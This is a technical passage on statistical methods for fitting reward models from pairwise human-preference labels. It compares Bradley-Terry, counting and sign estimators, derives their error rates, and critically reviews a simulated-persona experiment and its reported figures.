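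Suppose utilities are normally distributed and an annotator picks the better response with probability $\sigma(|\Delta|)$, where $\Delta$ is the utility difference. Annotators get 67.5% of pairs right if $\Delta$ has a variance of 1, 72.5% at a variance of 2, and 77.8% at 4. The paper attaches these figures to the variance of a single response's utility, but its formula gives them for the difference. If average quality varies between prompts as much as responses vary within a prompt, comparing responses to different prompts doubles the variance of $\Delta$. Doubling it from 1 to 2 raises accuracy from 67.5% to 72.5%. The paper proves that comparing across prompts can't lower accuracy on average when the utilities for each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of a common shape and annotators' accuracy rises with the size of the utility difference at a diminishing rate.

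In the experiments, cross-prompt labels produced better reward models than the same number of same-prompt labels, for both losses. To find out why, Sun and colleagues scored ten responses to each prompt with the true reward model. When they paired the two middle-ranked responses, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt training helped a great deal. When they paired the best response with the worst, cross-prompt training helped less. Randomly chosen pairs had reward gaps about as small as the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary preference data also lack contrast.

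Human annotators may not be able to compare responses to different prompts reliably. The simulated annotator had a single scale for every response to every prompt, but a person asked whether a good recipe is better than a good explanation of tax law may have no stable answer, or may favour the more interesting prompt. The accuracy gain depends on people making these comparisons as reliably as they compare two recipes, and the experiments, which used no human annotators, did not test this.

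### Counting wins

A developer can rank a fixed list of items without fitting any model, for example by Borda count or Copeland score. An item's Copeland score is the number of opponents it beats by majority.

Borda counts give the right order under any shared increasing curve, without the developer having to estimate it. If A scores higher than B, A beats every third item at least as often as B does, so A's overall win rate is at least as high. Strong stochastic transitivity is enough for this argument, even if no set of scores reproduces the choice shares exactly.

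When annotators have different tastes, Copeland scores can be the better choice. Under the symmetry assumption, the majority favours the response with higher mean utility in every pair, so a response with higher mean utility beats more of the others and gets a higher Copeland score. In the population that values the three responses at 5, 1 and 0 or at −2, 1 and 0, the Copeland scores are 2, 1 and 0, which matches the order of mean utility, whereas the Borda count puts B first. But a 51.5% majority counts the same as a unanimous one in a Copeland score, so every close pair needs enough labels to determine which response the majority prefers.

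Both kinds of count depend on who played whom. An item that has faced only weak opponents can have a higher win rate than a better item that has faced strong ones. A Bradley-Terry fit corrects for this by comparing items indirectly, through chains of common opponents. Fang and colleagues point out that counting methods are fast and robust but don't use these indirect comparisons. Raw win rates would therefore be a poor guide to model quality on Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often.

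Chatbot Arena has enough data for each item. Sun and colleagues cite a dataset of 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset for reward modelling, each response appears in only one comparison, so its win rate is either 0% or 100%. A new response has no win rate, but reinforcement learning needs a score for it immediately. A developer can only score it by assuming that responses with similar features deserve similar scores. The classifier on single responses extends the Borda count to new responses in this way, and the sign estimator does the same for the Copeland ranking when the majorities form a consistent order.

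## How each estimator's error changes with sample size

An estimator with the right target can still be the worse choice when labels are scarce. The sign estimator has no bias if annotators' deviations from mean utility are symmetric, but its sampling error shrinks more slowly than the Bradley-Terry estimator's. To a good approximation, the two kinds of error combine as

$$\text{total error}^2 \approx \text{bias}^2 + \text{sampling error}^2$$

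and only the second term falls as labels accumulate.

### The square-root rate

Take a linear reward model and annotators who all share one utility vector, so that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and its estimator has no bias. Suppose the differences in $d$ features are independent and normal with variance 1, and the utility vector has length $s$. The standard large-sample theory of maximum likelihood then gives an angular error, in radians, of about

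$$\alpha \approx \frac{1}{s}\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{n\,w}}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $w$ is the average variance of an annotator's choice, the same weight that appeared in the formula for decisive annotators. At $s=2$, $w$ is 0.151, so ten features and 1,000 labels give an error of about 7 degrees. Four times as many labels halve it to 3.5 degrees.

The number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $d-1$, because an error along the utility vector changes its length but not its direction. A model with 100 features therefore needs 11 times as many labels as one with 10. More decisive annotators reduce the number of labels needed. When $s$ is 10, the same accuracy takes about a nineteenth as many labels as when $s$ is 1.

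The weight on a feature takes more labels to estimate precisely when that feature hardly varies between responses. If responses differ a tenth as much in warmth as in detail, the weight on warmth needs roughly 100 times as many labels for the same precision.

When annotators' tastes differ, the Bradley-Terry estimator keeps its square-root rate but converges to the wrong direction.

### Separate scores for every item

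A leaderboard gives each item its own score and uses no features, so the number of unknown scores grows with the number of items. Fang and colleagues survey the theory for this case. Suppose a developer compares each pair of $N$ items with the same probability. As $N$ grows, the largest error in any score shrinks to zero if that probability is at least some constant times $(\log N)/N$. If the constant is 1, a leaderboard of 1,000 items would need about 3,450 comparisons, out of 499,500 possible pairs. With too few comparisons, some items are probably never compared with any others, so the data can't place them on the same scale as the rest.

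The estimator has a finite solution only if, however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. An undefeated item violates this condition, and its estimated score is infinite.

Preference data for reward models meet neither condition, because each response typically appears in only one comparison. The reward model therefore has to learn a function that scores responses from their features, and its error depends on how complicated that function is.

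### The rate for neural reward models

For a neural network that takes fixed features as input, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proves a rate that depends on the smoothness of the true reward function. Write $q$ for a number that combines the theorem's smoothness and regularity constants, with higher values for better-behaved functions. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the KL divergence between true and predicted choice probabilities falls at the rate

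$$n^{-q/(q+d)}$$

The theorem caps the divergence on each pair because one overconfident prediction could otherwise make the average infinite. The error in the predicted probabilities falls with the square root of this capped average, so halving that error requires $4 \times 4^{d/q}$ times as many labels.

If $q$ is much larger than $d$, the multiplier is close to 4, as in the linear model. With $q=4$ and ten features it is 128, and with 100 features it is about $4.5\times10^{15}$. These figures are for the worst-case reward function of a given smoothness. Real reward functions presumably depend on far fewer combinations of features, which would explain how reward models with thousands of features can learn at all. The theorem also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that training comes close to the best possible fit. It supports the use of neural networks in principle, but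 a developer can't use it to decide how many labels to buy.

A corollary converts an error in the estimated preference probability into an error in the reward difference by dividing it by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true probability. An error of one percentage point changes the reward difference by 0.04 when $p$ is 50%, and by about 1 when $p$ is 99%. The paper concludes that developers should compare responses that are fairly close in reward.

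The two responses in a pair shouldn't be too close in utility, however. If they differ in a single feature, the information one label gives about that feature's weight is the variance of the choice multiplied by the squared feature difference. This peaks when the utility difference is about 2.4, where 92% of annotators agree. Closer pairs are less informative because the choice is mostly noise, and pairs further apart are less informative because annotators' choices are already predictable.

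### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues ask which pairs a developer should collect, and identify two quantities that determine how quickly a Bradley-Terry fit learns to rank responses. One is the pair's margin, the difference between its two true scores. If the error in the estimated difference is smaller than the margin, the estimate picks the right winner, so pairs with wider margins can be ranked correctly despite larger errors.

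Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the distinctions that matter on the test pairs. For two candidate reward functions $f$ and $g$, write $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ for the score differences they assign to a pair. Connectivity is

$$\lambda = \min_{f,g}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}$$

It is low if two reward functions nearly agree on the training pairs but disagree a lot on the test pairs, because the training labels then can't be used to distinguish them. It equals 1 when both sets of pairs come from the same distribution.

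When each response has its own score, connectivity depends on which pairs are compared and how often. If a developer compares ten responses in a chain, each with the next, connectivity is about 20 times lower than if the developer compared every pair equally often. If the scores are all close together, estimating the difference between the first and last responses takes nine times as many labels with the chain as with every pair compared, because the errors in the chain's nine links add up.

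The main theorem bounds the average squared error in the score differences on the test pairs by a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{\lambda\,c_B}\left(\text{complexity} + M_B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The complexity term measures how easily the class of reward models can fit random noise. All scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, $M_B$ is the largest possible loss on one label, and $c_B$ is the slope of the logistic curve at $2B$, the largest possible score difference. With $B=1$, dividing by $c_B$ multiplies the bound by 9.5. With $B=3$, it multiplies the bound by about 405, because choices on the most lopsided pairs are nearly certain.

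This bound is loose for linear models. Their complexity term falls like $1/\sqrt n$, so the bound on the squared error does too. The bound on the error itself therefore falls like $n^{-1/4}$, slower than the true rate of $n^{-1/2}$. The theorem's dependence on $\lambda$ is more useful than its dependence on $n$.

To turn an error in scores into a share of correctly ranked pairs, Pukdee and colleagues pick a threshold $k$. A pair can come out in the wrong order only if its margin is below $k$ or its error is at least $k$, so

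$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{margin}\ge k) - \frac{\text{average squared error}}{k^2}$$

For example, if 90% of pairs have a margin of at least 1 and the average squared error is 0.04, accuracy is at least 86%.

A more general version of the theorem adds terms for when the reward model can't represent the true scores, and those terms don't shrink as $n$ grows. This version still assumes that the labels follow a Bradley-Terry model with some set of scores, so it covers a network that is too simple but not annotators who disagree.

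### Margin and connectivity in experiments

The synthetic experiments used 16 items and a small neural network. In one, Pukdee and colleagues kept the true order of the responses but spaced their scores evenly, which widened the smallest margins. This raised accuracy substantially when there were few labels, but the gain shrank as labels were added. The gain was largest on the pairs that originally had the smallest margins.

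Another experiment varied how the rejected responses were chosen while keeping the true scores fixed. Connectivity was about 3.3 when every response was equally likely to be the rejected one (in the version of the measure used here, matching distributions don't give exactly 1). It fell to 0.03 when the rejected responses were almost all bad, and to 0.006 when they were almost all good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. This fits the definition of connectivity, which is based on the two reward functions that are hardest to tell apart, while the true one may be easier to find. Choosing rejected responses to maximise connectivity helped only when margins were already wide.

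The earlier simulation with distorted choice shares shows both sampling error and misspecification. The score error is the distance between the estimated scores and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores.

| Labels | Score error, model right | Score error, model wrong | Probability error, model right | Probability error, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 512 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.069 | 0.100 |
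| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.029 | 0.072 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The score errors are similar in both columns until the last row, where the gap is small enough to be chance with only five runs. The probability errors differ more. With the wrong model, the probability error was still falling at the largest sample size, so we can't tell from the table how much of the 0.066 would remain with unlimited labels.

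None of the columns shows a square-root rate. At that rate, the 1,024-fold increase in labels would have cut the score error by a factor of 32, but it fell by factors of only 2.5 and 3.5. The network had more than 4,000 weights, so the smaller datasets had fewer labels than the network had weights. With the right model, the final fourfold increase in labels barely reduced the error, which suggests that the training procedure was limiting accuracy by then.

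Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity on four real preference datasets. They trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs from each, using a linear head on fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested all four models on pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, with labels from another reward model.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity | Accuracy |
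|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

SHP, a dataset of general comparisons, did better than the two safety-focused datasets even though its margins were smaller. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to SHP's higher connectivity, and they attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to UltraFeedback's wider margins.

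The evidence is thin because four datasets can't separate the effects of two variables, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test data. That match should have given it a connectivity close to 1, but the measured value was 0.0009, lower than SHP's. The measure depends on the single worst direction among thousands of features, which 10,000 pairs may be too few to estimate. HH-RLHF also had nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and slightly wider margins, but its accuracy was no better. The experiment does support the simpler advice to collect pairs that resemble the ones the reward model will judge.

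### Why the sign estimator converges more slowly

The sign estimator's rate depends on the balance between two quantities. Let $\theta$ be a candidate direction at an angle of $\alpha$ radians from the true direction. As in the earlier conversion from angles to disagreement rates, the two directions disagree only on pairs in two thin wedges. If the features vary equally in every direction, these wedges hold a share $\alpha/\pi$ of all pairs.

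The first quantity is how much worse $\theta$ is with unlimited labels. The true mean utility difference is close to zero on the pairs in the wedges, so the majority for the right winner is slim. The average size of this majority is proportional to $\alpha$, as is the share of pairs in the wedges. Multiplying the two gives an excess loss of about $C\alpha^2$, where $C$ is a constant.

The second quantity is how far chance can move the loss in a finite sample. Only the roughly $n\alpha/\pi$ labels in the wedges matter, and the random part of a sum of $m$ labels grows like $\sqrt m$. Dividing by $n$ gives a fluctuation proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$. With $d$ features there are many more directions that might happen to fit the noise, which raises the fluctuation to about $K\sqrt{d\alpha/n}$, where $K$ is another constant. A wrong direction can win as long as the fluctuation is at least as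 large as the excess loss. The two are equal when

$$C\alpha^2 = K\sqrt{\frac{d\,\alpha}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha = \left(\frac{K}{C}\right)^{2/3}\left(\frac{d}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss has the same kind of curvature, but a small turn of the weight vector changes the loss on each label by an amount proportional to $\alpha$. Its fluctuation is therefore proportional to $\alpha\sqrt{d/n}$, which shrinks faster than the sign estimator's as $\alpha$ gets small. Setting this fluctuation equal to $C\alpha^2$ gives the square-root rate. Halving the error takes 8 times as many labels for the sign estimator and 4 times as many for Bradley-Terry. Reducing it tenfold takes 1,000 times as many for the sign estimator and 100 times as many for Bradley-Terry.

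In the population with utility vectors $(2,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, the sign estimator has little information for distinguishing the true direction from nearby ones. A direction 5 degrees from the truth ranks 2.8% of pairs differently, or 28 out of 1,000. On those pairs, the right winner gets about 50.8% of labels. On average, the true direction therefore matches more labels than the other direction by less than one, while chance typically shifts that difference by about five.

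### The claim of a first polynomial bound

Aouad and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. Under the symmetry assumption and some conditions on the features and annotators, the angular error is at most

$$\left(\frac{K}{C_0}\right)^{2/3}\left(\frac{d-1+\log(\log(n)/\delta)}{n}\right)^{1/3}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(\log(n)/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$, where $C_0$ measures the curvature. The abstract calls this the first polynomial finite-sample bound in its setting, meaning that the error falls like a fixed power of $n$, whatever the number of features. The body of the paper claims more cautiously to be "among the first".

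The claim rests on a comparison with methods that attempt a much harder task, estimating the whole distribution of preferences, and whose rates get worse as features are added. If the error fell like $n^{-1/d}$, halving it with ten features would take 1,024 times as many labels. Maximum score estimation is a closer comparison, because the sign estimator is the same estimator in the linear case, and its cube-root rate has long been known. *Cube Root Asymptotics* (Kim and Pollard, 1990) proved the rate for a fixed number of features and derived the distribution of the errors. *Non-Standard Asymptotics in High Dimensions* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and Ritov, 2019) let the number of features grow with the sample. The 2025 paper cites neither Manski nor Kim and Pollard, but its use of the estimator to recover mean utility from a heterogeneous population is still new.

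The theorem also applies only once the sample size reaches some $n_0$, at which the estimate is already within a chosen angle of the truth, at most 45 degrees. Consistency guarantees that $n_0$ exists, but the theorem gives no formula for it, so we can't tell from the theorem whether a given sample is large enough. The constants $K$ and $C_0$ also depend on the number of features, so the bound doesn't show that the error grows only as $d^{1/3}$.

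One condition requires that, in every direction, some annotators lie close to the mean. The population with vectors $(2,-1)$ and $(0,1)$ violates it, because its annotators are all the same distance from the mean. The curvature argument still works for that population, so the condition simplifies the proof but is not needed for the rate.

Smoothing can improve on the cube-root rate. Horowitz showed that his smoothed maximum score estimator converges at a rate of at least $n^{-2/5}$ if the choice probabilities are smooth enough. At that rate, halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many labels. Aouad and colleagues train with a steepening sigmoid, so their method is closer to Horowitz's estimator than to the exact one in their theorem.

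### Where the errors cross

Invented constants make the tradeoff easy to see. Suppose there are ten features, heterogeneity gives the Bradley-Terry estimator a bias of 0.23 radians (13 degrees), and the errors are

$$\text{Bradley-Terry: } \sqrt{0.053+\frac{10}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{sign: } \left(\frac{10}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

where 0.053 is the squared bias.

| Labels | Bradley-Terry error (radians) | Sign error (radians) |
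|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The Bradley-Terry estimator is more accurate at 100 labels and the sign estimator at 1,000. The crossover comes at about 510.

The crossover is very sensitive to the constants. It moves to about 5,400 labels if the bias is halved, or to about 6,300 if the sign estimator's error is doubled instead. Because both errors depend on the ratio of features to labels, the crossover for a model with 2,880 features would be at about 147,000 labels if nothing else changed.

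For the population with vectors $(2,-1)$ and $(0,1)$ and independent normal features, large-sample formulas, including Kim and Pollard's, give the constants and therefore these typical errors in degrees. The last column is for a sign estimator whose sigmoid stops steepening at $\lambda=5$.

| Labels | Bradley-Terry | Sign, exact | Sign, $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17° | 20° | 17° |
| 1,000 | 14° | 13° | 9° |
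| 10,000 | 13° | 6° | 3° |
| 100,000 | 13° | 3° | 2° |

The exact sign estimator becomes more accurate than Bradley-Terry at about 800 labels. Stopping at $\lambda=5$ leaves a bias of about 2 degrees, but reduces sampling error enough to give the lowest total error at every sample size from 1,000 to 100,000. With more labels, the remaining bias would start to matter, and a steeper sigmoid (larger $\lambda$) would be more accurate. The best final $\lambda$ therefore depends on the amount of data and isn't always the largest possible.

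These figures are for two features and two kinds of annotator. To find the crossover for a real reward model, a developer would have to estimate the bias by simulating annotators similar to the real ones.

### Confidence intervals

Errors in a linear Bradley-Terry fit are approximately normal in large samples, so the usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The textbook standard error assumes the model is correct. When it isn't, developers can use the "sandwich" formula, which measures how much the labels' contributions to the slope of the loss vary. If each annotator labels many pairs, developers should first sum each person's contributions, because labels from one person aren't independent.

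These corrections fix the interval's width but don't remove the bias in its centre. In the population with vectors $(2,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, the true mean weight on warmth is zero, but the Bradley-Terry estimator converges to 0.14. With 1,000 labels, the 95% interval would include zero a little under half the time. With 10,000, it would typically run from 0.10 to 0.18 and almost never include zero.

For leaderboards, a survey by Fang and colleagues reports that confidence intervals for individual scores also rely on approximate normality, which researchers have now proved for fairly sparse networks of comparisons. Intervals for an item's rank are harder to construct, because a rank depends on all the scores and changes in whole steps. Fang and colleagues describe the Gaussian multiplier bootstrap as an effective way to construct them. This method keeps every comparison and repeatedly multiplies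 each one's contribution by a new random number to measure how much the ranking changes.

If a developer fits each known group separately and averages the estimates by population share, the variance of the average is the sum of each group's variance times its squared share. When EM has estimated the groups, this formula omits the uncertainty about which annotators belong to which group. Resampling whole annotators and rerunning EM each time better reflects that uncertainty. The profiled estimator with an unknown choice curve has no comparable formula, because its convergence rate is unproven.

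The ordinary bootstrap fails for the sign estimator. Resampling treats the dataset as the population, which works when the observed loss has nearly the same shape around its minimum as the true loss. This holds for Bradley-Terry, because sampling noise moves the minimum but hardly changes the curvature. The sign estimator minimizes the 0-1 loss, which is a step function when computed from data. Within about $n^{-1/3}$ of the minimum, its random steps add up to changes as large as those in the true loss. More labels don't help, because the region that matters shrinks as their number grows. The refitted estimates therefore reflect random features of the one dataset, and their spread doesn't match the estimator's real error.

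Subsampling avoids the problem by refitting on much smaller sets of labels drawn without replacement. The full dataset approximates the population well for samples this small. The developer then uses the cube-root rate to rescale the spread of the refitted estimates. With 100,000 labels and subsamples of 1,000, the spread is divided by $100^{1/3}$, or 4.6, rather than the 10 that a square-root rate would give. *A Consistent Bootstrap Procedure for the Maximum Score Estimator* instead generates new labels from a smooth estimate of the choice probabilities, and in its simulations this works better than resampling smaller sets. *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* constructs confidence sets that are valid at any sample size, even when the data can't determine a single direction.

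The simplest option for a reward model is to hold the sigmoid's $\lambda$ fixed. The loss is then smooth, the errors are approximately normal once there are enough labels near the boundary, and the sandwich formula applies. The resulting confidence interval doesn't account for the small bias from smoothing or any bias from asymmetry. In the population where 10% of annotators find irreverent humour deeply offensive, the interval would narrow, as labels are added, around a direction more than 40 degrees from the true mean.

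## Testing the estimators against a known mean utility

No human dataset comes with a known mean utility, so Aouad and colleagues simulated a population of annotators whose utilities they knew, drew labels from it, and measured how close each estimator came to the mean. Most of the published numbers for the sign estimator come from this one experiment, in their 2025 preprint.

### Two hundred simulated personas

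The personas come from a published set of more than 2,500 "digital twins". Each twin is a record of one real American's answers to about 500 survey questions on demographics, personality, money and behaviour in economic games. A language model that reads the record can answer new questions in that person's place. Aouad and colleagues used 200 twins. They picked half by sorting the respondents into 100 clusters and taking the most central person in each, and drew the other half at random from the rest. Small clusters therefore get more weight than they would in a purely random sample.

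The 43,834 pairs come from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. For each persona and each pair, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read a summary of the survey answers and two versions of a conversation with an AI assistant. It was asked which version it would find more helpful if it were the human in the conversation, and had to answer only "1" or "2". The researchers used the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini gave to "1" and "2", rescaled to add up to one, instead of the answer itself. In one of their examples, a user complains about a mean boss, and one persona prefers the first reply with a probability of 85% while another prefers it with a probability of exactly 50%. Two randomly chosen personas differed by 10 percentage points on average.

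To turn these probabilities into utilities, Aouad and colleagues fitted a separate linear reward model to each persona. The features were the 2,880 numbers in the last hidden layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. A probability holds much more information than a single choice, so these fits need far fewer pairs than fits to ordinary labels would. The researchers used the average of the 200 fitted vectors as the true mean utility vector for the rest of the experiment.

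The researchers did not use GPT-4o-mini after that. To simulate each annotator, they drew one of the 200 vectors at random, picked five random pairs, and drew a label for each pair from the Bradley-Terry probability. They simulated 4,000 annotators this way and averaged all their results over 20 runs.

Every simulated annotator makes logistic choices and has utilities that are linear in exactly the features the estimators use. Only heterogeneity among annotators can then make the pooled Bradley-Terry model wrong, so it must cause any error that would remain with unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, an inference that no human dataset would allow.

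### The measured errors

With the personas as fitted, the Bradley-Terry estimate was 63 degrees from the true mean and the sign estimate was 42 degrees from it (rounded to 41 in the preprint's text). The Bradley-Terry estimate picked the wrong winner on 11.6% of the pairs, and the sign estimate did so on 8.2%.

Aouad and colleagues then exaggerated the differences between personas by moving each vector further from the mean, which leaves the mean unchanged.

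| Variance of the personas' vectors | Bradley-Terry angle | Sign angle | Bradley-Terry disagreement | Sign disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 times | 65.9° | 43.4° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8 times | 70.9° | 47.1° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 times | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The multiples apply to the variance, so in the last row each persona is about 3.5 times as far from the mean as in the first. The sign estimator does better in every row. As heterogeneity grows, its reduction in disagreement rises from 29% to 38%, but its reduction in the angle stays between 33% and 34%. Aouad and colleagues' claim that its relative advantage grows with heterogeneity is therefore true of disagreement but not of the angle.

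EM did better with two groups than with three or five, and the two-group version improved on the pooled Bradley-Terry fit. The sign estimator beat all three versions without using annotator identities.

The comparison puts EM at a disadvantage, because five labels give little evidence of which group a person belongs to. Many real annotators supply far more. InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors ranked responses to 33,000 prompts, or about 800 prompts each. If the experiment followed the preprint's pseudocode, which doesn't weight groups by size, small groups also had too much influence on the EM estimates. The result is therefore a reason to prefer the sign estimator when each person labels a few pairs, but it is weak evidence about a stable team of annotators who each label many.

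### Two discrepancies in the preprint

Disagreement fell from 12% to 8% according to the abstract, and from "roughly 13% to less than 8%", a 40% reduction, according to the main text. The appendix table has 11.6% and 8.2%, a 29% reduction. The appendix figures are the most precise, and the abstract's 8% agrees with them, so 29% is the safer number to quote.

The other discrepancy matters more. Four thousand annotators labeling five pairs each would produce 20,000 labels, but the main text gives the training set size for the same headline result as 200,000. One figure could have an extra or missing zero, or the researchers could have used more annotators or more pairs per annotator for the larger runs.

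The number of labels would change how we read the 63-degree error. If there were 2,880 features that varied equally, and identical annotators whose utility differences had a spread of 1, sampling error alone would put the Bradley-Terry estimate roughly 40 to 50 degrees off with 20,000 labels and about 15 degrees off with 200,000. An error of 63 degrees could therefore be mostly sampling error with 20,000 labels but not with 200,000, at least when the features vary equally.

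It would matter for EM too. If the extra labels came from giving each annotator 50 pairs instead of five, the algorithm could sort about 76% of annotators correctly instead of 59% in the earlier example, where the two groups choose the first response 55% and 45% of the time.

### Large angles, few wrong winners

The disagreement rates are about a third of what these angles would imply if the features varied equally in every direction, probably because many of the mistaken weights are on features that hardly vary. That leaves the question of why the angles are so large. Some of the error may come from the way gradient descent treats uneven features. Suppose all annotators have the utility vector $(1,1)$, and the first feature has a variance of 25 while the second has a variance of 1. If the weights start at zero, the first training steps move them in the direction

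$$\Sigma\beta = (25,\,1)$$

because the feature that varies more has more effect on the loss. A developer who stopped there would have an angular error of 43 degrees and a disagreement rate of 6%. This is the same pattern as in the experiment, a large angle with few wrong winners, and it appears without any heterogeneity or any shortage of labels.

Longer training would fix the example, but the weight on the second feature needs roughly 25 times as many steps to settle as the weight on the first. With 2,880 features, responses may vary thousands of times less along some directions than along others. A developer watching the validation loss would probably stop long before the weights along those directions settled, because they barely affect the loss. Weights that start from random values, as they did in the fits to individual personas, also keep some of that randomness in the directions where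 responses hardly vary.

The same problem affects the target. GPT-4o-mini's probabilities don't determine a persona's weight in a direction where the responses barely differ, so part of the "true" mean vector is also an arbitrary result of how the researchers trained it. Part of the 63 degrees may therefore come from comparing two arbitrary sets of weights.

Whether only the disagreement rate matters depends on how the language model is trained on the reward. If scores are normally distributed and reinforcement learning is limited to a fixed KL divergence from the starting model, the policy gets a share of the achievable gain in mean utility equal to the cosine of the angle between the rescaled vectors. The measured disagreement rates correspond to rescaled angles of about 21 degrees for the Bradley-Terry estimate and 15 degrees for the sign estimate, so policies trained on them would get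 93% and 97% of the possible gain. If training could instead push the language model equally far in every feature direction, the raw angles would apply, and the shares would be 45% and 75%.

Real training probably lies somewhere between these cases, and its direction isn't random. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) points out that policy optimisation can systematically favour responses that the preference model overvalues, which amplifies the model's errors instead of averaging over them. Aouad and colleagues scored 43,834 pairs from an existing dataset. A fairer test would train a language model on each estimate, generate new responses, and compute their true mean utility. This is possible because the simulated population's true utility function can score any response.

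### The run without heterogeneity

The heterogeneity table starts with the personas as fitted and has no row in which all the annotators are identical. Such a row would show each estimator's error when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, and therefore how much of the 63 degrees is bias.

The existing rows allow a rough guess. Quadrupling the variance raised the Bradley-Terry angle by only 2.7 degrees. The bias from heterogeneity should grow roughly in proportion to the variance when the variance is small, so one can draw a straight line through the first two rows and read off its value at zero. This gives:

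| | Bradley-Terry | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Angle without heterogeneity (extrapolated) | 62° | 41° |
| Disagreement without heterogeneity (extrapolated) | 11.3% | 8.0% |

If these guesses are roughly right, the sign estimator would outperform the Bradley-Terry estimator by about 21 degrees in a population with identical preferences. Bias from heterogeneity can't explain that gap. With identical annotators, the Bradley-Terry estimator is maximum likelihood under the correct model, so it should be hard to beat, although the theory behind that expectation assumes many more labels than features.

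Differences in training are the most likely explanation. At the start of training the two losses have about the same slope, but the sign estimator's learning rate was a hundred times higher, so each step moved its weights about a hundred times as far. Aouad and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both estimators on held-out labels. This should have caught a Bradley-Terry fit that predicted badly, but not necessarily one that predicted well with weights that pointed in the wrong direction. EM's gain with two groups could have a similar cause, since EM starts near the pooled Bradley-Terry estimate and then trains further.

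The extrapolation could be wrong because it assumes that the straight line continues below the first row, and the table gives no standard errors. The bias might instead rise steeply at first and flatten out before the first row, although the Bradley-Terry angle was still increasing at 12 times the variance.

The lower rows support the theory, since heterogeneity seems to hurt the Bradley-Terry estimator more. As the variance rises from its fitted value to 12 times that, the gap in disagreement between the two estimators grows from 3.4 to 7.0 percentage points. But the experiment can't establish that heterogeneity accounts for most of the other estimator's advantage at the level of disagreement found among the personas.

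### How real the personas are

The linear utilities fit GPT-4o-mini's answers less closely than Aouad and colleagues suggest. They measure the fit by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that runs from 0 to $\log 2$ (about 0.69). On held-out pairs it averaged 0.08, which they call a good fit. But 0.08 is about the divergence between a choice probability of 70% and one of 30%, or between 95% and 65%. If the 0.08 is instead the square root of the divergence, which some software reports, the typical error would be nearer 11 percentage points, still as large as the average difference between two personas.

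An error shared by all 200 fits would shift the mean, while one specific to a single persona would look like a difference in taste that was absent from GPT-4o-mini's responses. The comparison of estimators is still valid in either case, because the fitted vectors remain a population with a known mean. However, both kinds of error weaken the claim that the population's disagreements resemble those of real people.

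Utility is also measured in an odd unit, GPT-4o-mini's confidence about what a persona would say, whereas in human data the unit is the spread of the noise in a person's choices. A persona whose survey answers make it easy to predict therefore gets larger utilities and more influence on the mean. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that language models predict digital twins' held-out survey answers with about 88% accuracy, but knowing somebody's religion and attitude to risk may not help much in guessing which list of space films they would find more helpful.

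One model also plays every persona, which probably makes the personas more alike than 200 real people would be, and the pairs are about helpfulness. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of responses limits the heterogeneity, and they scaled up the variance to compensate. Scaling only enlarges disagreements the personas already have. It can't add a group that finds a response deeply offensive if no persona does, and the sign estimator has the most trouble with such groups.

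Aouad and colleagues take the sign estimator's success in the simulation as evidence that it is robust, since the simulation breaks the theory's assumptions, including exact symmetry. Measuring how badly the population breaks them would be more informative. Because all 200 vectors are known, one can compute the exact choice share for every pair and count the pairs on which the majority favours the response with lower mean utility. If this happened on 1% of pairs, asymmetry would hardly matter, and the experiment wouldn't have tested robustness to it. If it happened on 7%, asymmetry could account for most of the sign estimator's remaining error.

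### Results on human feedback

The version of the paper accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 adds tests on real human-feedback datasets. According to its lay summary, the sign estimator predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method and several approaches that explicitly model groups of users. The summary doesn't include the margins or the names of the datasets.

Tests on human data avoid the objection that the annotators are artificial, but the natural measure for them is held-out pairwise accuracy, which rewards predicting the majority's preference rather than ranking options by mean utility. The sign estimator has an advantage on this measure because its training loss counts wrong predictions.

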